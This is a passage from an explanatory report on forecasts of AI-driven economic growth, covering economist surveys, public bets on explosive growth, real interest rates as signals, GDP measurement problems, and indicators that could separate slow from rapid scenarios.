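The economists relied heavily on historical base rates of growth, and most often explained the gap between impressive AI and modest growth by slow, uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some worried that in the rapid scenario, unrest or large numbers of people leaving work would reduce output.

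The economists surveyed may not be typical of their profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds and ended up with 69 economists, only two of them from the group they had identified as well known. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for other ways in which people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from their colleagues.

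### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares published forecasts and concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If so, sceptics and enthusiasts would mostly agree about growth once they agreed about what AI could do.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from differences in the growth they expect under the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

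That last figure is tiny partly because economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. They disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of at most 6.7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But with such a small expected effect on growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by just 0.13 points. If they had all expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same gap would have changed the forecast by more than 3.5 points.

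Respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the disagreement.

A survey of Anthropic's staff and US adults gives Cunningham some support. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least four fifths of their own job by then. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect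 jobs.

However, people who all expect AI to destroy jobs can still make very different growth forecasts. Clancy and Besiroglu are a better test because they agreed to assume the same AI and still gave odds that differed by a factor of ten. Karger and colleagues therefore seem closer to the truth about growth.

### Knowledge or the familiar range

The economists forecast growth of 3.5% even in an economy with machines that surpass people at most tasks. That is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. They may know something about how slowly economies change, or they may have stayed close to growth rates they had seen before.

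The elasticity formula used earlier for bottlenecks gives a rough idea of what the forecast implies. In the rapid scenario, economists expect output per hour to grow by 3.2% a year up to 2030 and 4% a year around 2050. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and all of this growth comes from moving people out of tasks that machines take over. People would still be doing about 60% of their present tasks in 2050, two decades after AI became able to do most of them as cheaply and reliably as people can.

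Adoption could be that slow, because a firm gains almost nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same, and reorganising a business is expensive. But AI would probably keep getting cheaper after 2030, so leaving the work to people would become more and more costly. The forecast therefore holds only if the obstacles to adoption last for decades.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently. A survey by Korinek and colleagues suggests that this could matter. They asked US adults what they expect from AI and put the answers into their economic model. The median answers matched the substantial scenario, in which GDP grows by about 4% a year from January 2026 to January 2030, based on the GDP figures in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*. When Karger and colleagues asked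 the public directly about growth, the answer was 2.4%. The gap may reflect slight differences in the samples and periods, or errors in the model, but people may also expect a lot from AI without adjusting their growth forecasts to match.

Later results from the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the Karger survey, are similar. In February 2026, its regular expert panel raised the probability of the rapid scenario but barely changed its economic forecasts. In another round, the panel thought rapid progress could double GDP growth in advanced economies and add ten years to life expectancy, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. By October, about 80% of each group the institute surveyed expected life at the end of 2030 to be broadly similar to life in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark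 Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

The panel may have underestimated AI itself. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI used AI to solve one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Moll and Imas cite this as a sign of an explosion in AI's abilities. One early success doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, and it doesn't test their views on the economy.

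The 3.5% probably reflects both. The economists' case for slow adoption is evidence, but nobody has a record of forecasting growth in conditions like these. The economists' range of 1% to 7% is more informative than their median, but it is probably still too narrow.

### Forecasts from the AI companies

People at AI companies often name much higher figures. According to EconoTimes, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, though he called the prospect outlandish. The extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic has GDP at about the same level, which would require average growth of about 9% a year from January 2026.

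AI company staff see new models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them about AI's abilities. Early access helps them less in predicting how hospitals or builders will use those models. They also benefit financially if investors believe them.

Elon Musk said in September that AI could double US growth to 4% in 2027, while the Federal Reserve's median forecast was 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Large banks expect growth of 1.9 to 2.5% that year, down from 2.6% in 2026, because they think AI investment is past its fastest growth, according to *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Growth of 2% in 2027 would prove Musk wrong, but it would be only weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s.

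### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll bet $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Three other people joined the bet, with Andrew Ho staking $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

At these odds of 4 to 1, someone who bets on fast growth breaks even if its probability $p$ satisfies

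$$4p = 1-p$$

which gives $p$ = 20%. If both sides care only about expected winnings, MacAskill must put the chance above 20% and Moll must put it below. The bet doesn't reveal how far above or below. Moll would have accepted these terms at 1% or at 15%.

The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* exclude several ways of winning on a technicality. The parties measure growth from the highest level GDP per person had reached at least a year earlier. Without this clause, a 15% slump followed by a full recovery within a year would count as growth of almost 18%. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet.

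A bet gives people a reason to state their claim precisely and to avoid exaggerating. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine on both sides. Still, several things separate the odds from what the bettors believe:

- Money may be worth less to people in a much richer world. If a dollar is worth half as much after fast growth, the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%.
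- If AI kills everyone, nobody collects.
- The parties put no money aside, so each depends on the other's honour and ability to pay in 2033.
- Publicity may be worth more to a bettor than the stake.

MacAskill's terms partly address the first problem. If he wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or on reducing other threats to humanity's survival, where money might still be valuable. The amounts also rise with inflation.

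Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to transform the economy, made two earlier bets on growth in gross world product (GWP), both described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. He wins each bet if GWP exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan each took the other side, also at 4 to 1. The stakes are shares of a stock-market fund instead of dollars, because a few thousand dollars would be trivial after explosive growth, while the shares would be worth more if stock prices rose with the economy.

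Barnett argues that people can copy AI workers much faster than they can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, and points to the decades of regulation that held back nuclear power. He also asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade, but the bet requires growth of only 30%, so he overstates what Barnett has to show.

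The bettors may disagree on the probability of explosive growth, even though all three bets break even at 20%. Growth of 15% in one country for one year is a much easier target than 30% for the whole world, although its deadline is a decade earlier. One year of fast growth also wouldn't establish that it will last. But Moll would win even if income per person grew by 12% a year for seven years, more than doubling.

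### What interest rates suggest

Few people bet on growth directly, but millions of investors have a stake in it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth. Halperin also worked on the Karger survey.

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, since extra money will matter less to them later. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. People who expect to die have little reason to save either. A standard formula for the real interest rate combines these effects:

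$$r \approx \rho + m + \theta g$$

Here $\rho$ measures impatience, $m$ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\theta$ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and $\theta$ set to 1, the rate is about 3%. If investors were certain of 30% growth, it would be about 31%.

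A mere possibility of fast growth has a much smaller effect. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20% in five years. With the same values for impatience and $\theta$, the real rate on a ten-year loan rises by about 1.2 percentage points. A 20% chance of extinction within the ten years would raise it by about 2.3 points, so we can't infer from a high rate whether investors expect fast growth or extinction.

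Chow and colleagues test the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades and these long periods overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. But surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

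Interest rates are evidence only of what investors believe, and many investors may not have thought seriously about explosive growth. Someone who has thought about it and bets on higher rates could wait years for others to agree. Rates also depend on how income is distributed. If workers expect to lose their wages to AI, they have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. New products could also keep money valuable to rich people, a case that Chow and colleagues consider. Rates respond to many other things, including government borrowing and AI companies' demand for money to build data centres.

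Recent news about interest rates is mostly about inflation, so it is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s. Most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate two or three times in the next four months to bring inflation down, according to 凤凰网. US mortgage rates, which reflect longer-term borrowing costs, are close to 7%. Subtracting expected inflation of about 2.5% leaves a real rate of about 4.5%, part of which covers the lender's risks and costs. Investors clearly aren't confident that a growth explosion is near, but a 20% chance of one would raise rates so little that other influences could hide the effect.

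A market on growth itself would be more informative. In his episode of the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Basil Halperin says that he regularly looks for a long-term prediction market on advanced AI or very fast growth and has never found a good one. Most forecasters on popular forecasting sites have no real money at stake.

### Growth that GDP could miss

Even after an explosion, the official figures might not show one. Phil Trammell, the economist who repaired the proof by Aghion and colleagues, explained why in an interview with Epoch AI. Growth in real GDP is roughly an average of the growth in each product, weighted by its share of spending:

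$$g \approx \sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

A product that doesn't exist yet has no share of spending, so GDP figures can miss much of what people gain when it first appears. Its share then rises as it becomes affordable, and falls once people have nearly all they want. Suppose AI doubles the output of some goods every year while everything else grows by 2%. If those goods make up 5% of spending, GDP grows by 6.9%. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 1%, GDP grows by only 3%, although their output is still doubling.

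This resembles the Baumol effect, but Trammell points out that it could happen even after machines do all work. People would spend most of their income on products that machines could already make fairly well, but not yet in abundance. The average growth rate would then mostly reflect growth in those products, however abundant everything else became.

Trammell illustrates the underlying problem with a medieval economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles real GDP, so enough horses would give the economy a higher GDP than a modern country. But no number of horses would give people what an ordinary American has today. Measured growth also depends on the order in which things are invented, so two countries could start and end with the same goods, prices and tastes yet record different growth.

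Economists could therefore be right about 3.5% growth but wrong about how much life changes, and Moll could win his bet even if AI transforms the world. Trammell, though, thinks it would be strange for measured growth to stay near its present rate indefinitely after full automation. He thinks growth will more likely than not be ten times as fast as now within 50 years. Believers in acceleration could use measurement error to explain away any disappointing figure, so they should say in advance what other evidence they would accept. Barnett and Sanders did this by agreeing that Barnett wins if world energy consumption rises by 30% in a year, even if GWP doesn't.

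### Observations that would separate the views

The Karger survey provides a useful set of predictions to check. These are economists' median forecasts for 2030 under each scenario:

| Indicator | Starting point | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 8% | 13% | 24% |
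| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 55% | 54% | 52% |

Adoption best distinguishes the scenarios, because forecast adoption is three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Productivity matters more for growth but is harder to interpret, because spending on data centres can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, and a cut in that spending can lower it. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that large technology companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, and that economists see a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession.

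Slow productivity growth in the early years would also be weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Trammell gives the example of a worker who has to write an email and then discuss it on a call. AI could write the email, but the worker would have to study it before the call, so writing it herself is quicker. AI saves no time until it can do both tasks, and then it saves the time spent on both at once. If much work is like this, productivity gains will come later and more suddenly than we would expect from counting automated tasks.

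Evidence from inside the AI companies arrives earlier. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

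METR's estimate is evidence for a feedback loop in AI research and a reason to expect capable AI sooner. It doesn't show whether the loop will keep accelerating, which would require progress to keep speeding up even when the supply of chips and money grows no faster. It also doesn't test whether better AI speeds up the rest of the economy. Moll and Imas can therefore accept the estimate without changing their growth forecast.

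Owners' share of income is a more direct sign that machines are replacing workers across the economy, because it should rise towards 100% as they do. When Trammell updated Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion, this share and the other measures were as flat as before. He warns that such tests may give little notice because they measure what is already happening.

A measure for individual products might give more warning. When someone buys a coffee, part of the price pays the café's staff, part goes to its owners, and the rest pays suppliers, who have workers and owners of their own. Tracing every payment back gives the share $k_i$ of product $i$'s price that ends up with owners of capital:

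$$k_i = c_i + \sum_j a_{ij}k_j$$

Here $c_i$ is the share that goes directly to the product's makers as owners of capital, and $a_{ij}$ is the share they spend on supplies of type $j$. Government tables of trade between industries have the data needed to solve these equations. If $k_i$ reached 1, machines could make the product, and everything used to make it, without any workers. For semiconductors, $k_i$ has stayed at about one half. A steady rise in that figure would be an early sign of the machine economy that growth models describe, though the detailed data come out only every five years.

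The best test of the dispute between Clancy and Besiroglu is how fast the economy grows once AI does a large part of the work. In Epoch AI's simulations with added frictions, growth reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. If firms hand over that much work within a decade but growth stays below 4%, Besiroglu should lower his estimate from 65% to about 12%, assuming this outcome has a 5% chance under his view and a 70% chance under Clancy's. Clancy would have to raise his estimate if machines started taking over 6 or 7% of the remaining human tasks each year and productivity growth rose towards 10%.
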